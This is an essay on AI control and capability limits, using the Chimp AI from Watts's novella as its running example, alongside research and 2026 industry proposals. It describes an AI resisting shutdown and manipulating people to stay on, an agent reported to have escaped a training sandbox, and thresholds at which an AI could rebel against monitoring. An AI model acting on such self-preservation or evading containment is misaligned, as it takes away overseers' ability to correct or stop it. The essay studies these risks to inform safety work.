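Watts has talked about AI in several interviews, and his views differ somewhat from those of his mission planners. In *God Is A Virus*, Obrist asked him how a book by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms had changed his mind about AI. Watts used to think that a conscious machine wouldn't care whether it survived unless somebody programmed it to, because animals got their survival drive from evolution. Solms persuaded him that consciousness and the survival drive might be inseparable. In this theory, consciousness exists to deliver feelings, feelings measure needs, and only something with a stake in surviving has needs. Watts isn't sure that Solms is right, but says he has had to throw out large parts of his earlier work.

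The Chimp doesn't have to be conscious to resist a mutiny. Watts gives the reason in another interview, *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence* (McLaughlin, 2024), when asked whether there was any hope of getting a superintelligent AI to share human interests. He replied that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, and that a machine can't finish its task if someone turns it off. He doubts that even a booby trap under its hard drive would be enough to deter it, because the machine could manipulate somebody across the city into cutting the circuit.

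Watts is less worried about a superintelligence that takes its orders too literally. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, an AI ordered to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Watts objects that people know their boss doesn't want the whole planet made into paperclips, and that a machine cleverer than people would know it too. But he thinks "a dumb machine with infinite power" might do it. The Chimp roughly fits that description, having built gates for 66 million years without asking whether anyone still wants them. By Watts's reasoning, the planners would have been safer with a brighter AI, at least from this kind of mistake.

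A machine can understand what its makers meant without caring. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature intended and still use the loophole. A smarter Chimp might have understood the planners perfectly and kept counting gates. Its intelligence would have helped only if it already wanted to do what they meant.

Watts suggests testing an AI in a "terrarium", a software environment where it can't control anything real. The testers would give it a goal that is clear to humans but that a machine might misread, and see what it does. He guesses that a large language model would have no motives and would produce what an average person would have produced. He would still run the test because, as in Russian roulette, favourable odds don't make the risk acceptable. The planners could have tried this with the young Chimp, although no test could have covered a voyage of 66 million years. The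 test also depends on the AI being unable to get out of the terrarium. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an agent got out of a sandbox that OpenAI was using for training. In September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models as a result.

Watts suspects that people have overstated the value of science fiction as a warning. In an interview with Lightspeed magazine, he describes his cautionary story about linking human brains together, which covers everything that could go catastrophically wrong if Neuralink's implants worked exactly as advertised. A Neuralink co-founder liked it enough to recommend it to a reading group at the University of Toronto. The founder of a major AI company also liked it, and still hopes to build a hive mind. If the story's ideal audience could enjoy it without taking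 it as a warning, *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* is unlikely to change how companies design AI.

### Stunting and artificial stupidity

Researchers were already discussing deliberate limits on AI before the novella came out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered "stunting", or restricting an AI's mental faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. He argued that an AI with too little stunting might be clever enough to make itself more intelligent, while one with too much would be just another piece of dumb software.

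Two months after the novella was published, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) described a similar idea in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a human's ability. Video-game designers already do this when they make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot, so that the player learns where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle most kinds of mental work, so that it is no more capable than an average person.

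They based their limits on estimates of the human brain, which has about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. At roughly one bit per synapse, the brain can store at most about 10¹⁵ bits. They think an AI should have much less storage than that, and they consider anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe because the AI could then keep a copy of Wikipedia and have direct access to most of what humans know. They would also cap its operations per second at the human maximum.

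The Chimp has fewer synapses than a human, if Call to Reason is right, but its memory would exceed the 10-gigabyte limit. Under that limit, it could have kept about 150 bytes, or roughly one sentence, for each of its 66 million years. It could not have searched old recordings for conspirators, and the mutiny would have had a much better chance. A limit on speed would have helped the crew less, because a machine that thinks at human speed but never sleeps does a million times as much thinking as someone awake one day in a million.

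Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits aren't enough. A machine running at human speed could still think much better than any human, or it could upgrade itself or buy computing power online. They therefore assume that software limits will prevent this, and suggest that designers may need to copy some human biases into the machine. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which treats artificial stupidity as a distinct approach to AI safety, lists these biases among its practical measures. But it is hard to see why human biases in general would make an AI safer, since overconfidence is one of them and a more confident Chimp would wake the crew less often.

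Matching human limits exactly is also difficult. The designers would have to specify which questions a person could answer in a given time, and which answers they would probably give. A machine with that knowledge could pass any Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by asking questions. Fully describing human limits is therefore at least as hard as building a machine that can fully imitate a human. Trazzi and Yampolskiy use rough maximums instead.

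### Clever enough to help, too weak to rebel

Researchers who hope to use AI to help make AI safe face a new form of the planners' problem. They want a system clever enough to be useful but too limited to do much damage if its goals are wrong. In 2025, people concerned with AI safety argued about whether such a system can exist.

The doubters first argued that to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, a system would probably have to match or beat the best human experts. Its instructions would contain conflicts and gaps, and it would never get anything done if it asked a person about all of them. To ask only about the important ones, it would have to judge well which those were, and it could apply the same judgment to its own goals. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AIs. The doubters thought it would very likely discover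 that its goals differed from its makers', and then have little reason to help correct its own.

Others replied that an AI can do useful work even if it knows that its goals are wrong, as long as people keep it under control. They conceded that a system able to take over all safety research could probably also take over in other ways if it wanted to. But people could use a great deal of labour from weaker systems to align a stronger one that was just good enough to be trusted with the research, which is easier than aligning something vastly superhuman. The stronger system would need to reliably pursue the aims it was given, even on work that people can't easily check, but it wouldn't need to share all human values. They also questioned whether an AI's goals would be wrong at all.

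The dispute can be described with two thresholds, the capability *a* at which an AI becomes useful for the research and the capability *b* at which it could rebel successfully. A useful and safe system has to fall between them, so *b* must exceed *a* by more than the developers' error in aiming for the gap. The doubters think that the gap is tiny or nonexistent, and that companies in a race would overshoot it anyway. Their opponents can answer that developers can partly control both thresholds. Better monitoring raises *b*, and dividing the research into smaller jobs under human direction lowers *a*. But if alignment depends on a few breakthroughs that only a genius could make, dividing the research won't help much.

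The value of *b* also depends on what people put the AI in charge of. The Chimp is not very intelligent, but the planners gave it control of the ship, the cameras and the sleep pods before the voyage began. An AI in that position hardly needs to rebel, and it can resist the people on board with fairly little intelligence.

### A limit that can be raised

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is closer to the fear that a very intelligent machine will pursue the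 right goals in ways its makers can't foresee or follow than to the worry about an AI that rethinks its orders.

Unlike the cap on the Chimp, these limits would change. According to Constantin, they could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

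OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

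Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who isn't sure it is exactly right but prefers it to measuring computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. This counts against hardware limits like those of Trazzi and Yampolskiy, because a fixed limit allows more capability every year if developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware.

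Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued against basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning is the second stage, in which a model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems. Two labs could stop pretraining at the same perplexity, and one could then do ten times as much reinforcement learning as the other. The agreed measure would rate their models as equal even if one was far better at programming.

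Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since even a temporary limit would hold a lab back until it showed that its safeguards worked. But Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Labs would also be under pressure to judge their own safeguards adequate. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants the rules to be shared. The novel's mission planners had no competitors, but they left nobody able to revise their limit if it turned out to be wrong.

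### Small models with wide access

Less capable AI isn't always safer, because even a weak model can do harm if it has access to the wrong system. For example, if a company lets a small model fill in forms on live websites, the model could send the police a false tip about a crime without needing great intelligence.

A clumsy tip would probably do little damage, because the police would dismiss it. A more capable model might write one that detectives believed. The risk from a model depends on how often it makes harmful mistakes and how much damage each one does, and greater capability can make the mistakes rarer but more damaging. Suppose that over 100,000 tasks, a weak model makes 100 mistakes that each do one unit of damage, while a strong model makes one that does 50. The weak model does twice as much damage. If the strong model's mistake does 500 units instead, the strong model does five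 times as much damage as the weak one. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the models and their tasks, so a developer can't assume that a model is safe just because it is small.

The company in this example could prevent false tips by cutting off the model's access to live websites, without making it less intelligent. The equivalent on Eriophora would have been to let the crew decide when to be woken.
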